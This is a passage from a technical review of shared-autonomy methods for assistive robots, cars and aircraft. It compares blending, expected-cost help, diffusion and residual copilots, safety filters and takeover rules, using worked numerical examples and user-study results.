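On a seven-point scale of whether they would like to use the system, the grasping participants gave blending 4.9 on average and expected-cost help 4.1. They knew they were faster with expected-cost help, but one still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Recordings of their movements help explain why preferences differed. One person who preferred expected-cost help only pushed the stick sideways to correct the machine, because it was already moving forwards towards all three objects. People who preferred blending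 often pushed against the machine. In one such case, the person would have opposed it even if it had been given the right object, which suggests that the problem was how the machine moved towards the object rather than its guess about the goal.

The feeding results favor expected-cost help more clearly. Its success rate was higher than blending's, though only just significantly (p = 0.0498), and the evidence that it beat unaided steering was stronger (p = 0.021). With expected-cost help, eight of the 22 people never needed to switch modes. Blending was no better than unaided steering on success, time or mode switches. The hard part, turning the fork to face downwards, came at the start, and Javdani and colleagues think blending's help arrived too late. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me."

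The harder task may also explain why people in the second study preferred the method that took more control from them. We can't tell from these two studies, since one used roboticists with two joysticks and the other used local volunteers with a much more awkward interface. People also didn't simply want as much help as possible. On average, they ranked full autonomy, the fastest method, below unaided steering, though the difference wasn't significant. One complained that the robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

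Expected-cost help had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, but again the difference was not significant. Some users corrected small errors in the robot's estimate of where the food was, even though the method kept moving the fork back to the wrong place. Averaging over goals protects against uncertainty about what the person wants, but not against a position error that all the goals share.

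Committing to a single goal lets a robot use a slower, more thorough planner to find a faster movement, an advantage that these studies don't show. In a separate experiment, a person tied ribbons on boxes while a robot stamped them. People spent less time waiting for the robot when it used the expected-cost method, but results for total time were mixed because of this advantage of committing to one goal.

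### Doing without a fixed list of goals

Listing the possible goals is easy when they are three pieces of food, but harder in a kitchen, where the list would have to include opening the oven, wiping the plate, and whatever the person might want to do next with the sponge. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a large language model proposes the list and revises it as the scene changes. For example, once the arm has opened the oven, the model might add "put food in the oven". The person's joystick movements then raise or lower the probability of each proposal, and the language model writes code for the movements needed. If the person's commands fit none of the proposals, the system returns full control to the person.

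In a study with 12 people, the system reduced the time spent steering and improved satisfaction compared with existing methods, though participants still had to correct small errors in the generated movements. The system solves the problem of the fixed list, but it blends the person's command with help towards only the most likely goal, whereas Javdani's method acts on several goals at once.

Other researchers have removed the list of possible goals by training a *copilot*, a network that takes in the situation and the person's command and outputs the action to carry out. An early example is *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018). Its copilot learned by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. Part of the reward was for things that are always desirable, such as not crashing, and part came from the user, who might only indicate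 at the end whether the attempt had succeeded. Because the copilot practised on many attempts with different hidden goals, the value it learned for an action was in effect an average over the goals that fitted the person's command, which Javdani's formula calculates as an explicit sum.

Reddy and colleagues' copilot discards actions whose value is too low and carries out whichever remaining action is closest to the person's. It doesn't always choose the highest-value action because people steer by watching what their commands do, and their commands get worse if the device keeps ignoring them. If the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1, a copilot with a tolerance of 0.2 rejects everything below 0.8. With a tolerance of 1 it accepts any command, and with a tolerance of 0 it accepts only the best action.

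Reddy and colleagues tested the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and four people flying a real quadrotor. People with the copilot did better than either people or the copilot alone. The copilot had to infer the user's intention from the controls. Training it takes a great many attempts, so they trained it in simulation first, which reduced the burden on users.

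### Noise as the authority setting

Collecting examples of skilled work is often easier than designing a reward, and diffusion copilots learn from such examples. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic data, in this case the actions an expert would take in a given situation. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) use only part of this process. They add some noise to the person's command, then have the model remove it. The model removes the noise by moving the command towards what experts do, so the result keeps some of the original command but looks more expert.

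The noised command is

√s × (person's command) + √(1 − s) × (random noise)

where s falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps increases. The designer sets the ratio of noise steps used to the total number available. At a ratio of 0, the person's command goes through unchanged. At 1, almost nothing of it survives and the model acts alone. In between, the designer trades *fidelity* to the person against *conformity* to the experts.

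Suppose commands run from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and s = 0.64. The noised command is then 0.8 times the original plus noise with a typical size of 0.6. Full left and full right become −0.8 and 0.8, and can usually still be distinguished after the noise is added. Commands of 0.9 and 1 become 0.72 and 0.8, and the noise hides the difference. The method therefore preserves the person's broad intention and removes small errors, as intended, but it also removes small deliberate adjustments.

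Fan and Kennedy (2025), in *Diffusion-SAFE*, raise the noise level step by step to transfer control of a car from the driver to the copilot. This process avoids the collisions that averaging a left swerve with a right swerve can cause. A safety term also pushes each denoising step away from obstacles and the edge of the track. Handovers succeeded 93% of the time in simulation and 87% with a small real race car. Fewer than 3% of plans were unsafe at any noise level with the safety term, but the share rose sharply without it because the expert examples didn't cover every dangerous situation.

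Removing noise usually takes many steps. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FlashBack*, train a second network to jump to the end in one. They add no noise to the command, but treat it as an expert action that is already noisy. The assumed noise level sets how strongly the copilot corrects it. They tested the method on simulated pilots, including an expert policy that sometimes took random actions. This pilot's success rates were:

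| Task | No copilot | Multi-step diffusion | FlashBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 26.0% | 55.7% | 85.0% |
| Inserting a peg | 24.0% | 28.3% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a charger | 17.0% | 0.0% | 36.7% |

Multi-step diffusion sometimes did better than FlashBack, the one-step method. When the simulated pilot in Lunar Lander was merely too slow, multi-step diffusion raised success from 75.3% to 92.7%, while FlashBack raised it only to 80.3%. Speed also seems to account for less of the improvement than the design suggests. FlashBack took about 1 to 2 milliseconds per action in Lunar Lander, but multi-step diffusion took less than 20, already fast enough for 50 commands a second.

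Ten people then used a version of FlashBack to put pegs into holes with a real arm, which they could see only through a camera at the side. They succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 66.7% unaided, and their average time fell from 28.4 to 24.1 seconds. Sun and colleagues left multi-step diffusion out of this study because they couldn't find settings that worked, so they compared the copilot only with unaided control.

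### Learning only the correction

A copilot that needs many expert examples can be hard to justify, because a machine that can learn the task that well may not need a person to steer it. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, avoid this problem with a *residual copilot*, which learns only a small correction to add to the person's command. The designer sets the machine's authority by limiting the size of the correction.

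The copilot learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, which requires a simulated human. To build one, Sha and colleagues record less than five minutes of real steering. At each moment, the simulated human looks up similar moments in the recording and repeats what the person did next, with some random variation. This method is crude, but it keeps the simulated human close to real behavior.

Sixteen people tried the copilot on precise assembly tasks. Twelve novices meshed gears and inserted pegs, and four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. Success rates rose on all three tasks, by up to 30% for the nut, and users reported a lower workload than with direct steering. In simulation, Sha and colleagues also compared the copilot with a diffusion copilot trained on 2,000 successful expert attempts. The scores below measure progress through the nut-threading task, out of 1.

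| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Expert-trained diffusion copilot | Residual copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the human recordings | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Expert | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.74 |

The expert-trained copilot scored 0.61 on its own, but when it assisted the expert pilot, the pair scored less than half as much as either did alone. The residual copilot improved both pilots' scores on this task. On peg insertion, where the expert almost never failed alone and so had little to gain from corrections, it slightly reduced the expert's score, from 0.99 to 0.93.

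### Steering a pretrained robot model

A copilot could draw on the broad training of vision-language-action models. Zhou and colleagues' SAPS, described in the previous section, averages the person's command with the model's finished output. In further tests on ten simulated tasks with altered scenes, the model alone succeeded 15.0% of the time, while an expert user succeeded 98.8% of the time unaided and 92.6% to 97.4% with SAPS. For this skilled operator, SAPS mainly saved time and effort. The user gave commands in only 10.8% to 30.0% of time steps and finished in 11 to 13 seconds, compared with 46 seconds unaided.

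Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, bring the person's command in earlier, while the model is still generating its movement. They treat the command u as an imprecise measurement of the action the person wants, and apply Bayes' rule:

p(action | u) ∝ p(u | action) × p(action)

The last term is the action's probability under the model. The term before it measures how well the action fits the person's command, given how precise the designer assumes that command to be. Assuming a more precise command gives the person more authority.

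Suppose the model sees two equally good ways around a jug, at 7 cm/s to the left or 7 cm/s to the right, each with a typical variation of 1 cm/s. The person pushes left at only 3 cm/s, and the designer assumes a typical error of 3 cm/s in such commands. By Bayes' rule, the left-hand route is now about 98.5% likely, and the most likely speed on it is 6.6 cm/s. The arm passes safely on the left. If the model had happened to output the right-hand route, an equal blend would have moved the arm right at 2 cm/s, perhaps into the jug. (Assistron approximates this calculation, because doing it exactly would be too slow.)

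The model follows spoken instructions and makes the large movements. It hands control to the person when a wrist camera indicates that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the gripper. The person can also take control at any time. Seventeen novices used the system to rearrange a table in five steps, which included opening a drawer and putting a pen in a cup.

| | Model alone | Joystick alone | Assistron |
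|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of steps completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Average time | Ran out of time (7 minutes) | 305.9 s | 324.5 s |

Assistron was far better than the model alone, but slightly slower and less successful than the joystick. People steered or spoke only 56.5% of the time and reported less mental and physical effort, though they trusted the system less than the joystick. In a separate test on one task, Song and colleagues found that their method produced shorter movements than linear blending.

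### Unusual intentions and people who adapt

Javdani's formula weighs how much each action would help or hinder the person. Diffusion copilots and vision-language-action models don't measure this. They favor actions that were common in their training data, on the assumption that common actions are helpful. This works when people intend to do something common but execute it badly. But mistakes and unusual intentions are both improbable, and a model trained only on expert examples can't reliably tell them apart.

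Suppose the person in the jug example wants the jug and pushes straight towards it. The model has learned only to go around jugs. With the same settings as before, the most likely sideways speed is 6.3 cm/s in one direction or the other, so the copilot steers the hand away from the jug. If the designer assumes that the person's commands are accurate to 0.5 cm/s, the sideways speed falls to 1.4 cm/s. The person can then get much closer to the jug, but the copilot will also correct much less of a tremor.

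None of the user studies above measured how often this happens, because the experimenters chose the tasks and the copilots had suitable training for them. Sun and colleagues warn that training a copilot on clean expert movements may lead it to reject safe but unconventional ones, while training it on more varied examples makes it harder to separate skill from harmless experiment. They suggest adjusting the strength of help from moment to moment. Song and colleagues propose detecting commands unlike those in the model's training data and returning full control to the person, as Fu and colleagues already do when no proposed goal fits. Javdani's method has a similar weakness if the intended goal is missing from its list, but a designer can inspect the list and add to it.

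People also change how they steer once they have help, which most of these methods ignore. In the grasping study, some people let the machine do most of the work and gave only small corrections. A system that interprets every command as if the person were steering alone can misread these corrections. If the machine carries the hand too far right and the person pushes left to compensate, the system treats the push as evidence that they want the left-hand cup. Sha and colleagues make the same assumption when they train a copilot on recordings of unaided steering, and they suggest updating the simulated human as real users adapt.

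Getting used to the system can also help. One grasping participant disliked expected-cost help at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Short studies may underrate a copilot that takes practice, especially when participants already steer well without one. Zhou and colleagues tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who was highly experienced at controlling robots but had not trained with the system. On the real arm, he was 15.5% faster with SAPS than without it and equally successful, but he found it more work and preferred to steer unaided.

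## Third position: change the command only to prevent danger

Unlike blending and expected-cost help, a minimal-intervention filter needs no estimate of what the person wants. The designer specifies only what must not happen, such as the arm hitting the jug, and the person is free to do anything else.

This approach can help even when there is no goal to infer. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) gives the example of a person using a powered exoskeleton for rehabilitation, who may just want to wander around. A system that tries to infer a destination would fail, but one that prevents falls would still be useful.

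### Failure sets, safe sets and safety values

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) defines terms that many of these filters share. A *state* describes the device and its surroundings at one moment, including positions and speeds. The *failure set* contains every state that already counts as a failure. For a racing car, that means being off the track or touching another vehicle. The designer describes the failure set with a margin g, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative inside the set.

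The *safe set* contains only the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure indefinitely. This excludes some states outside the failure set, such as a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s, which hasn't hit anything yet but couldn't brake in time.

The *safety value* V is the smallest margin the device will ever have from now on if it takes the safest possible actions:

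V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here x is the state, u is an action and f(x, u) is the next state. The safety value V is the smaller of the current margin and the best safety value available at the next step. The safe set is the set of states where V is zero or more.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 40 m away, and can brake at up to 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so an emergency stop would leave it 15 m from the wall:

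h = d − v²/(2 × 8) = 40 − 25 = 15 m

If g is the distance d to the wall, h is the safety value.

### Last-resort and barrier filters

A *last-resort filter* passes on the person's command until the safety value reaches zero, then takes over completely with the safest action. If the driver coasts at 20 m/s, the filter does nothing for the next 15 m, or 0.75 seconds. Then it brakes at 8 m/s² until the car stops at the wall. (A filter that checks ten times a second has to switch slightly early, because a coasting car loses 2 m of margin between checks.)

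A *barrier filter* acts earlier and more gently, by limiting how fast the margin can shrink. At every step, it looks for the command u closest to the person's that keeps at least a fraction γ of the present margin:

minimize ‖u(person) − u‖², subject to h(next) ≥ γ · h(now)

Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds and γ is 0.9, so the margin may shrink by at most 10% per step, for example from 15 m to 13.5 m. Coasting would reduce it to 13 m, which is 0.5 m too low. Braking shortens the stopping distance, and each 1 m/s² of braking saves about 0.25 m of margin per step, so the filter applies about 2 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. If the driver keeps coasting, the filter brakes harder as the car nears the wall, peaking at about 6.6 m/s².

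The permitted loss has a large effect on when the filter starts to act:

| Filter | Distance at which it first brakes a car coasting at 20 m/s | Braking if the car is at 40 m and still doing 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier, 5% loss per step | 65 m | 5 m/s² |
| Barrier, 10% loss per step | 45 m | 2 m/s² |
| Barrier, 20% loss per step | 35 m | None |
| Last-resort | 25 m | None |

"Minimal intervention" can therefore mean intervening as late as possible, as the last-resort filter does, or making smaller but more frequent changes, as the barrier filter does. Oh and colleagues compared the two with 83 drivers in a racing simulator. They favor the barrier filter because a sudden takeover can confuse the driver.

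### Calculating the safe set

One formula describes the safe set for a car approaching a wall, but most devices are more complicated. The standard numerical method divides the possible states into a grid and solves the equation for V at every point. According to Oh and colleagues, even the best versions can typically handle only six continuous variables. With 100 values for each variable, a six-variable grid has a trillion points.

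If engineers know the device's equations well, they can sometimes reduce the problem to a few variables. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (2025), Dallas, Talbot and colleagues did this for a drifting car. Their safe set depends on how fast the car is rotating and the angle between where it points and where it is going. They calculated which combinations a driver can recover from by steering fully against the skid with no engine power, then fitted an ellipse inside that region. The ellipse excludes some recoverable states, but a computer can check it in less than 50 microseconds.

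They tested the filter on a real car that imitated driving on a slippery surface, while a driver drifted in figures of eight. The filter reduced the driving torque by up to 407 newton metres and added countersteering near the edge of the ellipse. In one case, they simulated the driver's unfiltered commands, and the simulated car spun out. Ordinary stability control works within a much smaller range of states, so the better-calculated safe set gave the driver more freedom.

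At each step, a filter by Broad and colleagues simulates the short-term results of about 10,000 commands, spread evenly over the full range of the controls, and discards those that lead to failure. The device then carries out the remaining command closest to the person's. The researchers learned the model of the device from data, in a form that lets a graphics processor simulate all the commands in parallel. The filter ran 100 times a second for a simulated balancing robot and 60 times a second for a simulated racing car.

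Twenty people operated both devices however they liked, told only to keep the robot upright and the car on the road. They stayed safe significantly more often, and for longer, with the filter than without it. The filter made more difference with the balancing robot, perhaps because people already knew how to drive.

The filter simulates the person holding roughly the same command throughout, so it sometimes rejects safe commands. Suppose it looks three seconds ahead in the braking example. A coasting car would travel 60 m in that time and hit the wall, so the filter rejects coasting even though the driver could safely coast for another 0.75 seconds. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes *predictive safety filters*, which avoid this mistake by checking whether a safe backup plan would still exist after the command. A predictive filter would allow another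 0.1 seconds of coasting because full braking could still stop the car before the wall.

Oh and colleagues instead learn the safety value by trial and error. Their racing simulator doesn't reveal its equations, and they describe each situation with 133 numbers, far too many for a grid. They train a neural network to estimate Q(x, u), the safety value if the car takes action u now and the safest actions afterwards. The highest Q available in a state is V, so the barrier condition becomes

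Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

They call this a *state-action control barrier function*, or Q-CBF. In the braking example, coasting has a Q of 13, braking at 2 m/s² has a Q of 13.5, and full braking has a Q of 15. If γ is 0.9, the threshold is 13.5, so the filter again applies about 2 m/s². The advantage is that the filter doesn't have to calculate the next state, so it needs no equations for the car's motion while it runs.

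The network has to experience many near-failures to learn where they begin. After each crash, the simulator restarts the car from a standstill, where it is rarely at risk, so Oh and colleagues had one policy speed the car up before other manoeuvres put it in danger. Training took 12.8 million steps over more than three weeks. With an exact Q, the filter would always have an acceptable command and would never let the car leave the safe set, but a learned Q is only approximate. Oh and colleagues didn't verify the network mathematically, and their evidence for its safety is how rarely it failed in tests.

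### Obstacles with several ways around them

A filter avoids the problem of averaging a left-hand route with a right-hand one, because it leaves either route unchanged if it is safe. But when the person pushes straight at the jug, the filter has to find the closest safe command, and the set of safe commands has a gap in the middle. Many barrier filters can't handle such nonconvex sets directly.

*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) solves this by calculating a separate safe set in advance for each side of each obstacle. A robot is clear of a rectangular box if it is to the left of the box, to the right, in front or behind. At every step, the computer chooses at least one of these sides for each box, along with the command closest to the human's that keeps the robot in the corresponding safe sets.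 Five boxes give 20 yes-or-no choices, or about a million combinations, but the calculation took 1.8 milliseconds on average.

In their study, 66 people steered a simulated robot through a maze with and without the filter. No one crashed when using the filter, and people reported less effort and a stronger sense that the robot followed their actions. They also finished faster, even though the comparison left out the time that unaided users lost to collisions. One participant said of using the filter, "I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route". A filter can therefore speed up a task without any information about the task, because users have less need to be cautious. Choosing more aggressive routes could be dangerous if the filter failed.

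Chaubey and colleagues also had a user steer a real arm holding a 19 mm peg through passages 32 mm wide, leaving 6.5 mm on each side. They reserved 3 mm of that for measurement errors and other disturbances. The arm completed five trials without a collision. The guarantee behind both results holds if the robot starts in the safe set, its motion follows known linear equations, and disturbances stay within expected limits.

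### Filtering a blend

A filter can keep the hand away from the jug but can't help it reach the cup. People with coarse interfaces may need both kinds of help, which is a reason to apply the filter to the output of another rule. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* applies the barrier after blending the human and machine commands, in the software that converts a desired hand position into joint angles, so it can protect the elbow and forearm as well as the hand.

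The researchers compared this barrier with a penalty for getting close to obstacles, which the arm could trade off against following its target. In one simulated test, they chose a path that grazed the frame of a shelf. The arm collided 44.1 times per run without obstacle avoidance, 19.3 times with the penalty and 16.8 times with the barrier. In a test with moving obstacles, the penalty led to slightly fewer collisions than the barrier, 1.6 against 2.1. But in both tests, contacts were shorter and shallower with the barrier. The barrier couldn't prevent every collision because the software moves the arm in small jumps and uses straight-line approximations to curved limits. It also made the arm's movement jerkier.

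Ten people then used the system in virtual reality. Blending alone tended to increase collisions, and adding the barrier reduced them again, but collisions were lowest with the barrier and no blending. The study was too small to establish these differences, but they suggest that the barrier was partly undoing harm caused by the blending.

A safety benefit may also be hard to detect when people already steer carefully. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025) combines barriers with blending for a legged robot. The machine's command has a weight of 0.3 in the blend while the operator leaves the joystick alone, and 0.1 when the operator moves it. Users had to intervene less, but the study found no statistically significant improvement in safety.

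### Filtering the machine's help

A filter that corrects the person's commands assumes that the machine is safer than the person. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) starts from the concern that the machine may be less safe. It cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which an automatic system with a fixed share of authority acted repeatedly on faulty sensor data. The paper's filter leaves the pilot's command unchanged and limits the assistance the machine adds to it.

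In their example, they set limits that keep the pilot's workload between a minimum and a maximum, because too little work can also be a problem if the pilot stops following what the aircraft is doing. They calculate workload from the size of the pilot's commands and how quickly those commands change. In an earlier design, the acceptable range depended on the actual flight, so a fault that slowly pushed the aircraft off course also shifted the range, and the filter kept accepting the faulty assistance.

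To prevent this drift, Uzun and Yildiz simulate the same pilot flying without assistance and base the range on that simulation. Another barrier limits how far the real flight can depart from the simulated one. Turning the assistance off is always an acceptable option for the filter.

They tested the method on a simulated F-16 whose pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows how much each kind of assistance changed the average tracking error compared with the pilot alone.

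| Assistance | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Drifting steadily | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Stuck at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter greatly reduced the harm from faults, but it removed more than half the benefit of assistance that was working properly. The "pilot" was a simple mathematical model. The method also assumes that the aircraft is stable when the pilot flies alone, so it wouldn't suit someone who can't control the device without help.

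### Blocking commands that don't help

Some filters judge whether a command helps with a known task. *Online User Assessment for Minimal Intervention During Task-Based Robotic Assistance* (Kalinowska, Fitzsimons and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter for a task in which a person swings a simulated pendulum upright by pushing a cart. The filter estimates whether the person's push or doing nothing would bring the pendulum closer to upright over a short period. If the push would be worse than doing nothing, the filter either blocks it or replaces it with the machine's own command. Any push in a useful direction gets through, even if it differs from the machine's plan.

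Twenty-eight people practised in three rounds. In the second round, the filter blocked unhelpful pushes for 18 of them. By the third round, when everyone worked unaided, error had fallen more in the group trained with the filter than in the control group, but the groups' success rates didn't differ significantly. More skilled people had fewer pushes blocked, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.14).

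In simulation, Kalinowska and colleagues replaced the human with random noise and let the filter substitute its own commands. The pendulum reached the upright position in all 100 attempts. This is impressive as assistance, but it goes far beyond preventing danger, because the filter determined the outcome.

Blocking unhelpful commands requires the designer to assume more than blocking dangerous ones does. The designer needs to be right about the jug to stop the arm from hitting it, but to stop the arm from moving away from the left-hand cup, the designer must also be right that the person wants that cup and that moving away isn't a useful detour. The person may want to look behind the cup, or may have changed their mind. The task-based filter therefore depends on knowing the person's goal, which minimal intervention was supposed to make unnecessary.

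The same method can enforce safety if the "task" is only to avoid falling. Kalinowska and colleagues tried this on a simple simulated runner. The filter overrode random input about 70% of the time, input from a low-skilled simulated user less than 40%, and input from a skilled one about 20%. The skilled user could run without help, so even this version intervened more than necessary.

### Who defines danger

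A filter also needs information about the person's intentions when the same event can be a success or a failure. For example, the hand has to touch a cup to pick it up, so the arm can never grasp anything if the failure set includes all contact. But if the set excludes contact with cups, the filter won't stop the hand from knocking over the wrong one. Designers can treat only hard impacts as failures, but they still have to decide how hard an impact must be to count.

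Oh and colleagues compare this choice to a social contract between the operator, the public and policymakers about the conditions in which a robot must operate safely. In principle, everyone can then see which failures the filter should prevent. A person at home may want to change which failures it prevents, perhaps to let the arm touch a plastic jug but not a glass one. *AnySafe* (2025) allows this without retraining. The user supplies an example of the failure to avoid, and the filter adjusts its safe set. In tests, this filter was about as safe as one trained for a single fixed failure.

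*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) infers the rules from the preferences of many people, who may want different things but agree that some actions are never acceptable. This reduces the designer's influence, but a rule based on shared preferences could miss a danger that affects only one person, such as a food allergy.

Some dangers are easy to recognize but hard to define. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that learns from camera images to prevent spills, so no one has to write equations for how sweets fall out of a bag. A person remotely operated a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles. When the person held the bag by its base and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement and the sweets stayed in. It slowed side-to-side movements slightly, and did nothing when the person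 held the bag closed at the top.

Other harms depend on more than the present situation. A spoon that has touched peanut butter may look the same as a clean one, but putting it in an allergic person's food is dangerous. The designer can include the spoon's past contacts in the state, but only after thinking of the problem. A failure set also divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, while many harms are a matter of degree. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* proposes extending its approach to graded costs by forbidding only actions whose cost is very high. The system then needs another method, such as the expected-cost method, to weigh the smaller harms against what the person wants.

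### Wrong models and overcautious filters

A safe set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 m/s², but the filter still assumes 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car now needs 40 m to stop. If the wall is 40 m away, the car has no margin left, but the filter calculates a margin of 15 m. If the driver coasts, the last-resort filter brakes only when the wall is 25 m away, and the car hits it at about 12 m/s. With the barrier filter from the earlier example, the car hits the wall at about 6.5 m/s. Acting early gives some protection against a wrong model but doesn't guarantee safety.

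Designers can add a safety margin around obstacles, as Broad and colleagues did, but they set its size by hand. The margin helps little if the camera misses an obstacle altogether. According to *Physical AI*, a separate safety check works only if its constraints are valid, it responds in time, and its failures are sufficiently independent of those of the system it checks. Using the same camera for both the filter and the machine's policy violates the last condition.

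Wide safety margins make filters overcautious. Kalinowska and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict obstacle avoidance stopped wheelchair users from manoeuvring close to a wall. Such a filter would also stop a user from pulling up to a desk.

*Overcaution* can also come from how a learned filter represents the world. Filters that use camera images usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a *latent*. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have nearly the same latent, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) measures this overlap by dividing the latents into cells and counting the safe actions that share a cell with an unsafe one. If 8 out of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, any filter that makes one decision per cell must either refuse at least those 8 or accept an unsafe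 action. Training a separate image encoder for safety reduced the overlap. The resulting filter refused fewer safe actions and reached more goals than other latent filters, but more of its attempts ended with the robot touching a wall.

Another approach limits unnecessary overrides directly. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that tests a sample of possible future actions and overrides the command only when a safe continuation is unlikely to exist. The designer chooses both a standard of safety and an acceptable risk of interfering needlessly.

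### When no safe action is left

All these filters work by keeping the device inside the safe set, but events outside its control can still move it out of that set. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m in front of the car at 20 m/s, h is 15 − 25 = −10 m, and no command can both satisfy the barrier condition and prevent a collision. Full braking would still be well worth doing, because it would reduce the impact speed to about 12.6 m/s. But choosing between braking and swerving into a parked car requires a judgement about which harm is worse, and the safe set gives no basis for that judgement.

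The filter also has to produce a command when the computer can't find one that satisfies the barrier condition. Dallas and colleagues add a *slack variable*, which lets the computer violate the condition with a large penalty. This keeps the controller running and helps it tolerate errors in the model, but the limit is no longer absolute.

The most cautious approach is to avoid any state from which another person's worst possible action could cause a failure. Oh and colleagues decided against this for racing because an opponent alongside can always swerve into the car. A filter that guarded against that would never let two cars race side by side, which would make overtaking impossible. They instead trained their filter with opponents that drove normally, and accepted that it couldn't guarantee there would be no collisions.

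## Fourth position: make the transfer of control explicit

Under any of the previous rules, a person who pushes the stick left and sees the arm keep going straight may not know why. A blend may have cancelled part of the push, a copilot may have treated it as a mistake, or a filter may have blocked it. Some designers therefore want the person to know at every moment who is in control.

One way to make the transfer of control explicit is traded control, in which one party has control at a time. Another is haptic shared control, in which the person and the machine both push on the same wheel or stick, so the person can feel what the machine is doing.

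### When a takeover is worth its cost

Traded control needs a rule for when to switch. A simple rule gives the person control whenever the machine's error gets too large. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, object that such rules ignore the cost of switching and the chance that the person won't take over. Their method, Flip-Team, minimizes one total cost for the person and the machine as a team. The total includes a running cost for whichever party is in control, such as tracking error and energy. Each transfer adds a cost h for the person, such as the effort of switching attention, and an agreed transfer also adds a cost a for the machine.

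If the person is in control, the machine gets control only when both parties choose the transfer. If the machine is in control and requests a handover, the person can always take over. The person can also try to override the machine without such a request, but this works only with probability p.

Let S be the expected saving from a takeover, meaning the future cost with the machine in control minus the future cost with the person in control. An attempted override costs h whether or not it works, and saves S with probability p. It is therefore worthwhile when pS ≥ h, or

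S ≥ h/p

If h is 2, the saving must be at least 4 when p is 0.5, but only about 2.2 when p is 0.9.

An agreed handover costs more, h + a, but always works. It is better than an attempted override when S is above a/(1 − p). With h = 2 and a = 3, the cheapest choice depends on S as follows:

| Chance p that an override works | Leave the machine in control | Attempt an override | Agree on a handover |
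|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | S below 2.2 | S from 2.2 to 30 | S above 30 |
| 0.5 | S below 4 | S from 4 to 6 | S above 6 |
| 0.3 | S below 5 | Never | S above 5 |

An override can be the best choice only if p is at least h/(h + a), which is 0.4 here. (Below that threshold, the published rule appears to contain an error. At p = 0.3 it calls for a handover once S passes a/(1 − p), or about 4.3, although a handover costs 5.)

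Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting the operator when p falls below the threshold, and estimating p from how often the operator overrides the machine when they have the chance. But a low rate could mean either that the operator isn't paying attention or that the machine is doing well. The rate also measures how often operators try to override, while p in the equations is the chance that an attempt works.

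The test of Flip-Team used a simulated quadrotor that had three seconds to descend to a target height. A second automatic controller, which corrected errors faster but at a higher cost, stood in for the human. Flip-Team's total cost was 40.5, which was 6% lower than the simulated human's alone (43.2) and 11% lower than the machine's alone (45.6). The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match these totals. A rule that switched control whenever the error passed a threshold had the highest total cost, 55.3. It averaged only 0.92 switches per run, compared with 1.8 for Flip-Team, so it probably did worse because of when it switched rather than how often.

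Banik and Hovakimyan chose the values of p themselves and left fitting them to real operators for later work. Their model also lets the human steer at full skill within a tenth of a second of a transfer, but experiments with drivers show that people need much longer.

### How long drivers need to take over

Some cars can drive themselves only in limited conditions and need the driver to take over when they reach those limits. The car then issues a *takeover request*, such as a sound or a vibration. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on what happens after the request. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

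In one cited analysis of 520 cases from the literature, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Across 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds. Drivers tend to respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly if they have been doing something mentally demanding. A minority take far longer than average, so a system designed for the average driver will leave some people too little time.

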